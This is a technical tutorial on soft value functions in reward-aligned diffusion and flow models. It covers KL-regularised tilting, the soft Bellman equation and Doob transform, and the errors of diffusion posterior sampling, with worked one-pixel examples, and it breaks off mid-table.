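# Soft value functions in diffusion model alignment: the quantity that guidance, value-based decoding and reinforcement learning approximate

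## What does it mean to align an image generator to a reward?

A diffusion model is a neural network that generates images, molecules or other data by starting from random noise and removing the noise in small steps. It is trained to imitate a large collection of examples. Its users often want something narrower, such as pictures that match a prompt, pictures that people like, or molecules that bind to a particular protein. Aligning the model to a reward means changing what it generates so that its outputs get higher scores from a scoring function (the reward) while staying close to what the model originally learned. The pretrained model before this change is called the base model, and p(x_0) is the probability it gives to a finished output x_0.

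### Noising and denoising

The training examples come from a simple recipe. Take a clean sample x_0, draw Gaussian noise ε of the same shape, and mix the two:

x_t = a_t x_0 + s_t ε

The index t measures how noisy the mixture is. At t = 0 the sample is intact, and at the largest t almost nothing of it remains. The functions a_t and s_t form the noise schedule. Lu (2026), in *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models*, gives two common schedules. The first, a_t = 1 with s_t = √t, adds noise without fading the image. The second, a_t = e^(−t/2) with s_t² = 1 − e^(−t), fades the image as the noise grows. Flow matching models, the family behind recent image generators such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX, use the linear blend a_t = 1 − t, s_t = t. For most of what follows, diffusion and flow models differ only in their schedules.

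A noisy state x_t does not settle which clean sample it came from. A brownish blur might have started as a dog or as a loaf of bread. Bayes' rule turns the mixing formula into a distribution over the candidates:

p(x_0 | x_t) ∝ p(x_0) exp(−‖x_t − a_t x_0‖² / (2 s_t²))

This is the posterior over clean samples. At high noise it is broad, and as t approaches 0 it shrinks to a single point.

The network is trained to predict x_0 from x_t and t with a squared-error loss. No network can do this exactly, because many clean samples can lead to the same x_t. The prediction with the smallest expected squared error is the posterior average, E[x_0 | x_t], which we call the denoised mean. A well-trained network outputs approximately this average in one call. The denoised mean need not resemble any real sample. For example, if an "image" is one pixel that is −1 or +1 with equal probability, then under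 the flow schedule at t = 0.5, a noisy value of x_t = 0.25 gives posterior probabilities of 73% for +1 and 27% for −1. The denoised mean is 0.46, a value that never occurs in the data.

The denoised mean has a second description, in terms of the density of noisy states. Write p_t for that density at noise level t. Its log-gradient, ∇ log p_t(x_t), is the score, and it points toward nearby states that are more probable. The density p_t is a mixture of Gaussians, one centred on a_t x_0 for each possible clean sample. Differentiating one such Gaussian at x_t multiplies it by (a_t x_0 − x_t)/s_t². Dividing the whole mixture's gradient by p_t(x_t) turns the mixture weights into posterior probabilities, which leaves

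∇ log p_t(x_t) = (a_t E[x_0 | x_t] − x_t) / s_t²

or, rearranged,

E[x_0 | x_t] = (x_t + s_t² ∇ log p_t(x_t)) / a_t

This is Tweedie's formula, which is older than diffusion models. Geneticists use it to correct inflated effect sizes. *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* highlights that the formula gives the posterior mean using only the density of the noisy observations, without knowledge of the prior.

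Some networks output the noise ε instead of x_0, and flow models output a velocity u_t, the average of ε − x_0 given x_t. The choice hardly matters for the theory because, as *Score Distillation of Flow Matching Models* (2025) explains, a linear transformation converts one of these conditional averages into the others. For flow models, the denoised mean is x_t − t u_t. Papers differ in the direction of time, which changes this formula. *Not All Prediction Targets Keep Training-Free Diffusion Guidance on the Manifold* (2026) puts clean data at t = 1, so it writes the same quantity as z_t + (1 − t)v. *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models*, a survey by Mirafzali and Marinescu (2026), uses one direction for diffusion and the other for flows. Below, clean data is always at t = 0.

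Generation runs the noising backward. The sampler draws pure noise, asks the network for the denoised mean, moves part of the way toward it, and repeats. In the standard discrete version, which Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation*, write out in full, each step has the form

x_(t−1) = A_t x_t + B_t E[x_0 | x_t] + σ_t z

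where z is fresh Gaussian noise and the schedule fixes the coefficients A_t, B_t and σ_t. There is also a deterministic sampler, the probability-flow ODE, which adds no fresh noise. With an exact score, both samplers produce the same distribution of states at every noise level. Lu warns against swapping one for the other when a question concerns whole paths, and the warning matters here. From a given x_t the deterministic sampler reaches exactly one finished image, while the posterior at that x_t may still contain thousands.

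### What a reward model measures

A reward r(x_0) is any function that takes a finished output and returns a number. For images it is usually another neural network. The oldest kind measures agreement with the prompt using CLIP, a model trained on image–text pairs. CLIP turns the picture and the prompt into vectors, and the score is their similarity. The aesthetic predictor is a small add-on to CLIP that estimates how highly people would rate a picture. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) notes that it takes only the image as input, so it does not penalize a beautiful picture for showing the wrong subject.

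Preference models such as PickScore, ImageReward and HPSv3 learn from people's choices between two pictures. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) describes the method they share, the Bradley–Terry model. It sets the probability that a person prefers picture A to picture B to 1/(1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))), where r is the reward given to a picture, and fits r to the recorded choices. PickScore learned from roughly 500,000 such comparisons, and ImageReward from about 137,000 expert annotations.

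These scores are fairly rough proxies. *HPSv3* (2025) reports how often each model picks the image that people preferred, on a test set where guessing would get 50%. HPSv3 reached 76.9%, though the test set comes from the same project. PickScore reached 65.6%, the aesthetic predictor 59.9% and plain CLIP 48.6%. An optimiser that pushes hard on such a score will eventually raise it by exploiting its errors.

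In chemistry, the reward often comes from a program that contains no neural network. The docking program AutoDock Vina, for example, estimates how strongly a small molecule binds in a pocket of a protein. More negative scores mean stronger binding, so the reward is the score with its sign flipped; *Derivative-Free Guidance in Continuous and Discrete Diffusion Models with Soft Value-Based Decoding* (2024) uses max(−score, 0). Vina doesn't provide gradients, so *KinetiDiff* (2026) estimates them by moving each atom coordinate up and down and rerunning the program. This takes 6N + 1 evaluations for a molecule of N atoms, or 181 for 30 atoms. Methods that need only the score's value are therefore appealing for rewards like this.

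All of these functions work only on finished outputs. A preference model, for example, is trained only on clean images. *Rethinking Test Time Scaling for Flow-Matching Generative Models* (2025) applied standard reward models to rough image estimates from early in sampling and found that the rankings disagreed with those of the finished images and were strongly biased toward simple, cartoonish pictures with hard edges. *KinetiDiff* suppresses its docking guidance in the early steps because a Vina score is meaningless for a cloud of atoms without coherent geometry. Many image models also add noise in a compressed latent space, so a decoder must turn the latent back into pixels before the reward model can score it.

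### The objective and its solution

Call the aligned model's output distribution q. The usual objective rewards q for high scores and charges it for moving away from the base model:

maximise E_q[r(x_0)] − β KL(q || p)

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(q || p) = E_q[log(q(x_0)/p(x_0))]. It is zero when q equals p and grows as q puts more probability on outputs that are unlikely under the base model. The temperature β > 0 sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

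The maximiser has a closed form. Define the reward-tilted distribution

p_tilt(x_0) = p(x_0) exp(r(x_0)/β) / Z, with Z = E_p[exp(r(x_0)/β)]

and assume that Z is finite. Taking logarithms gives r(x_0) = β log Z + β log(p_tilt(x_0)/p(x_0)). Substitute this for r in the objective, and the two terms that contain p cancel:

E_q[r(x_0)] − β KL(q || p) = β log Z − β KL(q || p_tilt)

The first term on the right does not depend on q. The second is never positive, and it equals zero only when q = p_tilt. So the best q is the base distribution with every output reweighted by exp(r/β). Ordinary conditional generation is the special case where β = 1 and r(x_0) is the log-probability of a label y given the image. The tilted distribution is then p(x_0 | y) by Bayes' rule.

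To see what β does, suppose the base model can produce three images, with probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 and rewards 0, 1 and 2.

| β | Reward-0 image | Reward-1 image | Reward-2 image | Mean reward | KL from base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no tilt | 0.900 | 0.090 | 0.010 | 0.11 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.890 | 0.098 | 0.012 | 0.12 | 0.0006 |
| 1 | 0.739 | 0.201 | 0.061 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| 0.25 | 0.025 | 0.138 | 0.837 | 1.81 | 3.67 |

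At β = 10 the output distribution barely changes from the base model's. At β = 0.25 an image that the base model produced once in a hundred tries makes up most of the output. As β → 0 the KL penalty disappears and all the probability moves to the highest-reward output that the base model can produce. This limit offers little protection for real image models, because a sampler that adds Gaussian noise gives every possible picture some tiny density, including pictures that score well only because they exploit a flaw in the reward model.

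The target depends on r and β only through the ratio r/β. Multiplying the reward by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten, so β values are not comparable between papers that use different reward models. Adding a constant to the reward does not change the target, because the constant cancels in Z. Bradley–Terry training determines a preference score only up to a constant, so this ambiguity does not affect the target.

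Notation for the temperature varies between papers. *NoiseTilt* (2026) uses β as above. Uehara and colleagues call it α, and also use α_t for the noise schedule. *Best-of-N Guidance for Test-time Diffusion Alignment* (2026) multiplies the reward by λ, so λ = 1/β. Lu uses β for the inverse temperature, so Lu's β = 4 is β = 0.25 here, and a large β means a strong tilt in Lu's notation but a weak one in ours. *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* (2026) mostly sets the temperature to 1 and drops it from the formulas. *Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees* (2026) minimises a cost c = −r and applies the KL penalty, with weight α, to the whole sampling path instead of the finished output, but the finished outputs still follow the same tilted distribution.

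Fine-tuning without the KL term can raise one score while lowering another. *Dense Latent Reward Alignment for Text-to-Image Flow Matching Models* (Khan, Yu et al., 2026) compares several fine-tuned versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval2, a test of whether images contain the right objects, counts and colours. Training on a composition reward with the KL penalty raised the composition score from 18.10 to 23.40 and the HPSv3 quality score from 6.66 to 7.13. A variant that used less compute and had no penalty kept most of the composition gain (22.70), but its HPSv3 score fell to 4.45, below the base model's. When this variant also trained on the aesthetic predictor, the aesthetic score rose from 5.17 to 6.91 and the composition score fell to 12.50.

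The comparison is suggestive, but it does not isolate the effect of the KL term, because the lower-compute variant also dropped classifier-free guidance, a standard technique for making images follow the prompt more closely. On a second benchmark, T2I-CompBench++, the model with the aesthetic reward still scored higher than the base model on composition. The reward that Khan and colleagues designed did well on both counts without any KL penalty, which suggests that a better reward needs less regularization.

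### Two places to intervene

One way to reach the tilted distribution is to change the sampling procedure and leave the network's weights frozen. The other is to fine-tune the weights until ordinary sampling produces that distribution. Fine-tuning requires a training run for each reward, but generating an image afterward takes no more compute than before. Changing the sampler requires no training of the generator, but every image takes more compute. Uehara and colleagues recommend combining the two by applying sampling methods to fine-tuned models, particularly when the reward is accurate.

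The simplest sampling method draws N finished images from the base model, weights each by exp(r/β), and picks from them in proportion to the weights, leaving the intermediate denoising steps unchanged. As N grows, this converges to the tilted distribution, but N may have to be very large. In the three-image example at β = 0.25, the target puts 84% of its weight on an image that the base model produces once in a hundred draws, and a batch of 20 misses that image about 82% of the time. The method also runs every rejected candidate through all the denoising steps, because it computes the reward only on finished images.

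It would be far better to act midway, by steering a noisy state toward a good outcome or by abandoning it early. But the sampler has to decide at x_t, and the reward exists only at x_0. In the one-pixel example, the reward function can score −1 and +1 but not 0.25, even though the sampler has to choose its next step from 0.25. Fine-tuning has the same problem. Flow-GRPO, the reinforcement learning method behind the comparison above, scores each finished image and credits every denoising step with the same result. Khan and colleagues point out that this single score doesn't show which step went wrong. Both approaches need a number for the noisy state itself that accounts for all the finished outputs it could still lead to. The soft value, V_t(x_t) = β log E[exp(r(x_0)/β) | x_t], provides this.

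## Why does exact sampling need a value for every noisy state?

A diffusion sampler passes through a series of noisy distributions to produce an output, and for the base model the noising process determines each one. To reach the reward-tilted distribution in the same gradual way, we need the corresponding series for that distribution.

### Noising the target

Suppose we had a large collection of samples from the tilted distribution and added noise to them with the usual recipe. At noise level t, the density of the noisy states would be

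p*_t(x_t) = ∫ p(x_t | x_0) p(x_0) exp(r(x_0)/β) / Z dx_0

The Gaussian noising formula p(x_t | x_0) does not involve the reward, so it is the same for the base model and the target. By Bayes' rule, p(x_t | x_0) p(x_0) equals p_t(x_t) p(x_0 | x_t). The factor p_t(x_t) comes out of the integral, and what remains is an average over the posterior:

p*_t(x_t) = p_t(x_t) E[exp(r(x_0)/β) | x_t] / Z = p_t(x_t) exp(V_t(x_t)/β) / Z

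So the noised target is the noised base distribution reweighted by exp(V_t/β), just as the clean target is the base distribution reweighted by exp(r/β). The constant Z is the same at every noise level. At t = 0 the state is the finished output, so V_0 = r.

This also explains why the soft value is the logarithm of an average of exponentials. Holderrieth, Chen and colleagues (2026) stress in *Diamond Maps* that this form follows from how diffusion models add Gaussian noise. The quantity exp(V_t/β) measures how much more common a noisy state becomes when the noise is added to the target instead of the base distribution.

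For a worked example, return to the one-pixel model, in which −1 and +1 are equally likely, with the flow schedule at t = 0.5. At x_t = −0.55 the clean sample is +1 with probability 0.1 and −1 with probability 0.9. Let +1 have reward 4 and −1 have reward 0, and set β = 1. Then

V_t = log(0.9 + 0.1 e⁴) = log 6.36 ≈ 1.85

A state that could lead only to −1 would have a soft value of 0. Compared with such a state, ours gains a factor of 6.36 in the noised target.

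The posterior changes too. Applying Bayes' rule to the target gives

p*(x_0 | x_t) = p(x_0 | x_t) exp((r(x_0) − V_t(x_t))/β)

so the probability of +1 rises from 0.1 to 0.1 × e⁴/6.36 ≈ 0.86. A single unlikely but well-rewarded outcome accounts for most of the soft value.

As the temperature β grows, the soft value of this state falls toward 0.4, its average reward. At β = 0.25 the soft value is 3.42, and as β approaches 0 it approaches 4, the highest reward the state can still reach.

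Because β is inside the average, a soft value for one temperature cannot be rescaled to give the value for another. This affects classifier guidance, an early steering method that adds the gradient of a classifier trained on noisy images. When the reward is log p(y | x_0) and β = 1, exp(V_t) is p(y | x_t), which is what the classifier estimates. Users often multiply the classifier's gradient by w > 1 to strengthen its effect. Lu points out that this raises p(y | x_t) to the power w, whereas the clean tilt requires the average of p(y | x_0)^w. The two are equal only at w = 1. In the one-pixel example with w = 4 (β = 0.25), raising 6.36 to the fourth power gives about 1,600, but the exact factor is about 889,000.

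### Working backward one step at a time

Knowing the noisy distributions does not yet tell a sampler how to move from x_t to x_(t−1). For that, split the average over finished outputs into two stages. Every route from x_t to a finished output passes through some x_(t−1), and once x_(t−1) is known, x_t carries no further information about x_0. Therefore

exp(V_t(x_t)/β) = E[exp(V_(t−1)(x_(t−1))/β) | x_t]

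This is the soft Bellman equation. Like any Bellman equation, it computes the value of a state from the values of the states that can follow it. Starting from V_0 = r, it gives the soft value at noise level 1, then level 2, and so on up to pure noise. The expectation is over the base model's denoising steps, which we assume reverse the noising exactly.

The best next step comes from an optimisation that we have already solved. At x_t, a sampler picks a distribution q over next states. It should favour states with high V_(t−1), and it pays β times the KL divergence from the base step p(x_(t−1) | x_t). This is the objective for finished outputs again, with V_(t−1) in place of the reward and the base step in place of the base distribution. Its solution is another exponential tilt:

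p*(x_(t−1) | x_t) = p(x_(t−1) | x_t) exp((V_(t−1)(x_(t−1)) − V_t(x_t))/β)

The soft Bellman equation guarantees that these probabilities sum to one. The best achievable score at this step is β log E[exp(V_(t−1)/β) | x_t], which equals V_t. So the soft value is also the highest expected reward any sampler can obtain from x_t after subtracting β times the KL divergence it accumulates on the way. In the example, the tilted posterior has an expected reward of 3.43 and a KL divergence of 1.58 from the base posterior, and the difference is 1.85.

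As a simplified example, suppose the next step from our state can lead only to a state L or a state R.

| Next state | Base probability | Chance of +1 from there | Soft value | Probability under the optimal step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0.126 |
| R | 0.20 | 0.50 | 3.33 | 0.874 |

The base model still reaches +1 with probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. The soft Bellman equation gives 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 27.8 = 6.36, as before. The optimal step moves to R with probability 0.87, and the next optimal step moves from R to +1 with probability 0.982. Their product is 0.86, which matches the tilted posterior.

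The equation averages the exponentials of the values, not the values themselves. A plain average of the values at L and R would be 0.67. In Lu's terms, exp(V_t/β) is a martingale along the base process, meaning that its expected value after the next step equals its current value. The soft value itself is not a martingale, and it tends to fall under base sampling because most runs miss the outcome that made it high.

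Now multiply the optimal steps along a whole run, from the noisiest level T down to 0. Each intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so all of them cancel:

p*(x_(T−1) | x_T) ⋯ p*(x_0 | x_1) = p(x_(T−1) | x_T) ⋯ p(x_0 | x_1) exp((r(x_0) − V_T(x_T))/β)

If the starting noise comes from p*_T(x_T) = p_T(x_T) exp(V_T(x_T)/β)/Z, the last value, V_T(x_T), also cancels. The probability of the entire run is then its probability under the base model times exp(r(x_0)/β)/Z. Summing over all the noisy states gives exactly the tilted distribution.

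The optimal steps take the sampler through the same sequence of distributions that we found by noising the target. If we multiply p*_t(x_t) by the optimal step and integrate over x_t, the V_t terms cancel and the result is p_(t−1) exp(V_(t−1)/β)/Z, which is the noised target at the next lower noise level.

### Small steps and the Doob transform

The third derivation makes the steps very short. Over a step of length δ, the base sampler draws from a Gaussian with some mean m and variance σ²δ. The optimal step multiplies this Gaussian by exp(V_(t−1)/β). Over such a small distance V is nearly linear, and multiplying a Gaussian by the exponential of a linear function moves its centre without changing its shape. Uehara and colleagues carry out this expansion. The new mean is

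m + σ²δ ∇V_t(x_t)/β

In the limit, the sampler's drift (its average direction of motion) gains the term σ²∇V_t/β. Probability theorists know this as the Doob h-transform, with h_t(x_t) = exp(V_t(x_t)/β). They use it, for instance, to describe a random process conditioned on an event at its end, in which case h is the probability of that event from the current state. (Uehara and colleagues print the extra drift as ∇ log v_t, but their v_t is already a logarithm, so the second one is a misprint.)

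*WTF?!* (Mammadov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also gives the equivalent deterministic sampler, which requires half of this correction. Diffusion models for text or protein sequences jump between discrete states, so they have no gradient to follow. Lu shows that the exact sampler for these models multiplies the rate of each jump by the exponential of the change in soft value divided by β.

The first derivation leads to the same correction. Taking log-gradients of the noised target gives ∇ log p*_t = ∇ log p_t + ∇V_t/β. Tweedie's formula applies to both scores, since the noise is the same, and subtracting one from the other leaves

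∇V_t(x_t) = β (a_t/s_t²) (E_tilted[x_0 | x_t] − E[x_0 | x_t])

where E_tilted is the average over p*(x_0 | x_t). Kim (2026), in *VaLoP*, states this identity for the flow schedule. In words, the gradient points from the average output that the base model expects to the average output that the target expects, given the same noisy state. If every output that x_t could still lead to has the same reward, the two averages coincide and the gradient is zero.

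In the one-pixel example, the base model's denoised mean is −0.80 and the tilted one is 0.72. They differ by 1.52 and the factor a_t/s_t² is 2, so the gradient of V_t is about 3.0. Differentiating V_t directly gives the same number. With this correction, the exact sampler moves up from −0.55 toward 0.72, whereas the deterministic base sampler moves down toward −0.80.

So an exact sampler for the target is an ordinary sampler with the network's prediction replaced by the tilted denoised mean. The factor that converts the difference between these two averages into a gradient is a_t/s_t², which for the flow schedule rises from 0.12 at t = 0.9 to 90 at t = 0.1. The same difference therefore produces a much larger gradient late in sampling, although by then the posterior is usually so narrow that the two averages barely differ.

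Kim also proves that the gradient of the expected reward, E[r(x_0) | x_t], is a_t/s_t² times the covariance between x_0 and r(x_0) under the posterior. The soft-value identity approaches this formula as β grows, when exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β. At small β the two can differ a lot. At our state the gradient of the expected reward is 1.44, less than half of the exact gradient of 3.0.

### What about the starting noise?

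The cancellation above relied on starting noise from p*_T, but ordinary samplers draw it from a fixed Gaussian. One remedy is to reweight the starting noise by exp(V_T/β), as Uehara and colleagues describe. Another is to make V_T the same for every x_T, which happens when the starting noise carries no information about the finished output. *Adjoint Matching* (2024) calls such a sampler memoryless. In a deterministic sampler, by contrast, x_T determines x_0. In the one-pixel model, half of the starting noises lead to +1, and KL-regularised control of a sampler without fresh noise leaves that share at 50%, although the target is 98%. Adding fresh noise during sampling breaks the link between x_T and x_0. For flow models, the memoryless schedule is σ² = 2t/(1 − t), which is infinite at pure noise and zero at clean data. DDPM, the original noisy diffusion sampler, is already memoryless. *Adjoint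 Matching* proves that fine-tuning with this schedule produces a model that users can afterward run with any amount of noise, including none. *Improved techniques for fine-tuning flow models via adjoint matching* (2026) reports having to clip the infinite noise near the start. Using a schedule with less noise loses exactness, since Dandapanthula and Boffi (2026), in *Are we really tilting?*, find that no practical non-memoryless schedule matches the exact tilt, even for Gaussian data.

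### The same quantity in other fields

Several fields arrived at this function independently of image generation, and their names for it still appear in diffusion papers.

Particle filters track a hidden quantity, such as an aircraft's position, by simulating many guesses and weighting each by how well it fits incoming measurements. *Twisted particle filters* (2012) improves them by reweighting the simulation's transitions with a positive function. The name "twisting" comes from the study of rare events and large deviations, which uses the same kind of reweighting. *An Introduction to Twisted Particle Filters and Parameter Estimation* (2015) also connects the idea to earlier work on branching processes.

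The optimal twisting function is the expected product of a particle's remaining weights. In diffusion alignment the only weight is exp(r/β) at the end, so the function reduces to exp(V_t/β). *Guidance for twisted particle filter* (2024) notes that with the optimal functions, the filter estimates its normalising constant with zero variance. But they are impossible to use in practice, because the filter would need their exact value at every point. *Monte Carlo twisting for particle filters* (2022) explains that computing these functions is typically as hard as computing the expectations the filter was supposed to estimate.

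Stochastic control steers a random process toward a low final cost while penalizing the effort of steering. The value function is the lowest total cost achievable from a state. A classical result, which *Adjoint Matching* credits to Kappen (2005), expresses it through the uncontrolled process alone, as −log E[exp(−cost)], so finding it doesn't require a search over possible controls. With a final cost of −r/β, this is −V_t/β. The steering penalty is the same KL divergence as before, because for diffusions with the same noise, half the average squared control, summed over the run, equals the KL divergence between the controlled and uncontrolled processes. Reinforcement learning with an entropy or KL penalty is the discrete-time version of this problem and the source of the term "soft value".

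| Field | Name | In the notation used here |
|---|---|---|
| Probability theory | Doob h-function | exp(V_t/β) |
| Particle filtering | optimal twisting function or potential | exp(V_t/β), up to a constant |
| Stochastic control | optimal cost-to-go, or value function | −V_t/β |
| Entropy-regularised reinforcement learning | soft value | V_t |
| Classifier guidance | probability of the label given a noisy image | exp(V_t), with r = log p(y given x_0) and β = 1 |

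Differences in sign and scale cause confusion. Control theorists minimise their value function and reinforcement learning researchers maximise theirs, although both describe the same optimal sampler. The term "value function" is also ambiguous. As *Adjoint Matching* explains, control theorists use it to mean the value under the best possible control. Reinforcement learning researchers call this the optimal value function, to distinguish it from the value of the current policy.

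Lu shows that −log(p_t exp(V_t/β)) satisfies the Polchinski equation, a differential equation from physics that describes how a physical system looks as one averages over finer details. Lu cautions that solving this equation is no easier than computing the average over finished outputs that it would replace.

### Is the value really necessary?

A sampler needs a value for every noisy state if those states must follow the noised target at every noise level. In that case p*_t/p_t must equal exp(V_t/β)/Z, which determines V_t up to a constant. In practice, samplers need only the differences in value between states at the same noise level, because guidance uses only gradients and particle methods only compare weights.

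A sampler that stays as close as possible to the base model's whole process also needs the soft value. The KL divergence between two processes is the divergence between their finished outputs plus the average divergence between their noisy paths given the finished output. If the outputs must follow the tilted distribution, the first term is fixed. The second is zero only when the noisy paths leading to each finished output have the same distribution as under the base model. The process with the optimal steps has this property, and any other process that reaches the same target has a larger KL divergence.

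If only the finished outputs have to follow the tilted distribution, a sampler can work without values for noisy states. Rejection sampling is the clearest example. It runs the base model to the end, keeps the output x_0 with probability exp((r(x_0) − r_max)/β), where r_max is an upper bound on the reward, and otherwise starts again. The kept outputs follow the tilted distribution exactly.

The soft value still determines how long this takes. From a given x_t, the chance of keeping a completion is exp((V_t(x_t) − r_max)/β). In the one-pixel example, this is exp(1.85 − 4) ≈ 0.12, so the sampler generates between eight and nine completions for each one it keeps. For the three-image model from the previous section at β = 0.25, a sampler starting from pure noise would need about 84 full runs for each image it keeps.

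The weighted choice among N finished images from the previous section doesn't need intermediate values either, because they cancel in the telescoping product. Particle methods need only a rough estimate of V_t to decide which runs to continue, and they use weights to correct for its errors.

A sampler can also skip the noising path and work only with clean samples. At t = 0 the gradient of the target's log density is ∇ log p(x_0) + ∇r(x_0)/β, which involves no average over future outputs. Langevin dynamics repeatedly moves a clean sample a small step along this gradient and adds fresh noise. In continuous time this leaves the tilted distribution unchanged, but Lu warns that this doesn't guarantee that samples started elsewhere will reach it. When good outputs lie in separate clusters, the sampler can stay in one cluster for an impractically long time, which is much of the reason for starting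 from noise.

A perfectly fine-tuned model implicitly contains the gradient of the soft value, even if training never computes V_t. The model predicts E_tilted[x_0 | x_t]. By the gradient identity, subtracting the base model's prediction and multiplying by β a_t/s_t² recovers ∇V_t.

The value function and the target distribution also depend on the choice of KL divergence. Mammadov and colleagues replace it with a transport cost, which measures how hard one must push each sample away from the base model's deterministic path. The value function for their optimal sampler is the reward at the end of a single path minus the transport cost of steering there, with no average over possible outputs and no exponential. Their method can also change the base model's proportions among outputs with equal reward, which the KL tilt preserves.

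Dandapanthula and Boffi cite recent proofs that exact sampling from the KL-tilted distribution is NP-hard even for certain quadratic rewards. Unless P = NP, no exact method can be fast on all such problems, even one that never computes a soft value.

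## What error comes from scoring the denoised average?

The estimate of the soft value that takes the least compute is the reward of the denoised mean, r(E[x_0 | x_t]). The network already predicts the denoised mean at every sampling step, so the estimate needs no training and no extra samples. Particle methods use it to rank candidates, and gradient guidance differentiates it. *Diffusion Posterior Sampling for General Noisy Inverse Problems* (Chung et al., 2022) introduced the best-known guidance method of this kind, diffusion posterior sampling (DPS).

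### How DPS takes a step

Write m for the denoised mean at the current noisy state. Each step of DPS then goes as follows:

1. Run the denoiser on x_t to get m.
2. Decode m to pixels, if the model works in a latent space, and compute r(m).
3. Backpropagate from r(m) to x_t. The chain runs through the reward model, the decoder and the denoiser, and it ends in the gradient of r(m) with respect to x_t.
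4. Take the base model's ordinary step to x_(t−1), then shift the result along this gradient by a chosen step size.

The backward pass makes DPS slow. In Kim's tests on an H100 GPU, DPS with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium took 54.5 seconds and used 43.9 GB of memory per 1024 × 1024 image. In the same codebase, a learned value model that scores noisy latents directly, and so skips the decoder and the denoiser's backward pass, took 19.0 seconds and used 28.2 GB.

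Chung and colleagues built DPS for inverse problems, in which the task is to recover an image from a measurement y = A(x_0) + n. The function A is known. It might blur the image or hide part of it, and n is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Uehara and colleagues treat this as reward alignment with a log-likelihood for the reward:

r(x_0) = log p(y | x_0) = −‖y − A(x_0)‖²/(2σ²) + constant

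The original DPS setting is conditional generation with β = 1 and the measurement as the label. A preference model can replace the reward without any other change to the algorithm, but the theory behind DPS covers only the original setting.

That theory is a bound on the error in the likelihood. The exact likelihood of the measurement given a noisy state is E[p(y | x_0) | x_t], which equals exp(V_t) here. DPS replaces it with the likelihood at the denoised mean, exp(r(m)). The theorem assumes Gaussian measurement noise, a function A whose gradient never exceeds some size G, and a finite average distance ρ = E[‖x_0 − m‖ | x_t] between the possible clean samples and their mean. For a single measured number it has the form

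|exp(V_t) − exp(r(m))| ≤ L · G · ρ

where L is the steepest slope of the Gaussian density. The proof is short. Moving x_0 away from m by one unit changes A(x_0) by at most G, each unit of change in A(x_0) changes the likelihood by at most L, and the clean samples lie a distance ρ from m on average.

Chung and colleagues give L as e^(−1/(2σ²))/√(2πσ²), with an extra factor for the dimension. This is right only at σ = 1. A Gaussian density is steepest one standard deviation from its centre, where its slope is e^(−1/2)/(√(2π)σ²). At σ = 0.1 the correct value is about 24, while the printed formula gives less than 10^−21. Their conclusion that the error bound shrinks as the measurement noise grows still holds after the correction, but the printed bound is far too small for precise measurements.

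Even the corrected bound is of little use for guidance, because it limits the error in the likelihood, while guidance follows the gradient of the likelihood's logarithm. If the exact likelihood is 10^−6 and the estimate is 10^−12, the two differ by less than a millionth, but their logarithms differ by 13.8. Likelihoods can easily be this small early in sampling, when few of the possible clean images fit the measurement. The theorem also does not bound the error in the gradient.

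### Two Jensen gaps

The error in the denoised-mean estimate has two parts:

V_t − r(m) = (V_t − E[r(x_0) | x_t]) + (E[r(x_0) | x_t] − r(m))

The last bracket is the first Jensen gap, which comes from scoring the average image instead of averaging the images' scores. It can have either sign, depending on how the reward curves between the possible outputs. The other bracket is the second Jensen gap, the soft value minus the average reward. It is non-negative by Jensen's inequality, because the exponential is convex.

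The second gap also has an exact interpretation. Inserting the formula for the tilted posterior p*(x_0 | x_t) into the definition of the KL divergence gives

V_t − E[r(x_0) | x_t] = β KL(p(x_0 | x_t) || p*(x_0 | x_t))

So this gap measures how much the reward changes the relative probabilities of the outputs that x_t could still lead to. It is zero only when all those outputs have the same reward.

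Papers usually refer to a single Jensen gap, but the term doesn't always refer to the same quantity. Kim uses it for the first gap. *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* uses it for the whole difference between r(m) and the soft value. However, the model in that paper learns the expected reward, so even perfect training would remove only the first gap. Chung and colleagues' theorem combines both gaps inside an exponential.

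The one-pixel model lets us compute each part. At the state used before, x_t = −0.55 with t = 0.5, the denoised mean is −0.8, the expected reward is 0.4 and the soft value at β = 1 is 1.85. The estimate r(m), however, depends on the reward at −0.8, a pixel value that the base model never produces. Here are three rewards that agree at −1 and +1 and differ in between:

| Reward function | r(m) | First gap | Second gap | DPS gradient |
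|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step: 0 below zero, 4 above | 0 | 0.40 | 1.45 | 0 |
| Line: 2(x + 1) | 0.40 | 0 | 1.45 | 1.44 |
| Hump: 2(x + 1) + 4(1 − x²) | 1.84 | −1.44 | 1.45 | 6.05 |
| *Exact value for all three* | *1.85* | | | *3.03* |

The three rewards define the same target distribution because only −1 and +1 occur. But DPS gives no guidance with the step reward and twice as much guidance as it should with the hump.

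The line is a linear reward, the case in which DPS is reputed to be exact. For a linear reward, the average of the rewards equals the reward of the average, so the first gap vanishes and r(m) equals the expected reward. But the second gap is still 1.45, so the estimate is less than a quarter of the soft value. DPS is therefore exact for the expected reward when the reward is linear, but generally not for the soft value.

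In inverse problems with linear A, the reward −(y − A(x_0))²/(2σ²) is concave, and the first gap equals −Var(A(x_0) | x_t)/(2σ²). This gap is never positive, so the two gaps partly offset each other, but they don't cancel in general. With Gaussian data, for example, the DPS gradient is too large by a factor of 1 + Var(A(x_0) | x_t)/σ².

### When is the expected reward close enough?

When rewards vary little compared with β, we can expand the exponential and the logarithm in the soft value to second order:

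V_t ≈ E[r(x_0) | x_t] + Var(r(x_0) | x_t)/(2β)

The second Jensen gap is then roughly the variance of the reward among the possible outputs, divided by 2β. Kim and *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* both justify using the expected reward by noting that it is the leading term of this expansion. The second paper also uses it because regression on the expected reward was more stable than regression on the soft value.

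The approximation depends heavily on the temperature. At our one-pixel state the expected reward is 0.4 and the variance is 1.44, which gives:

| β | Soft value | Expansion |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
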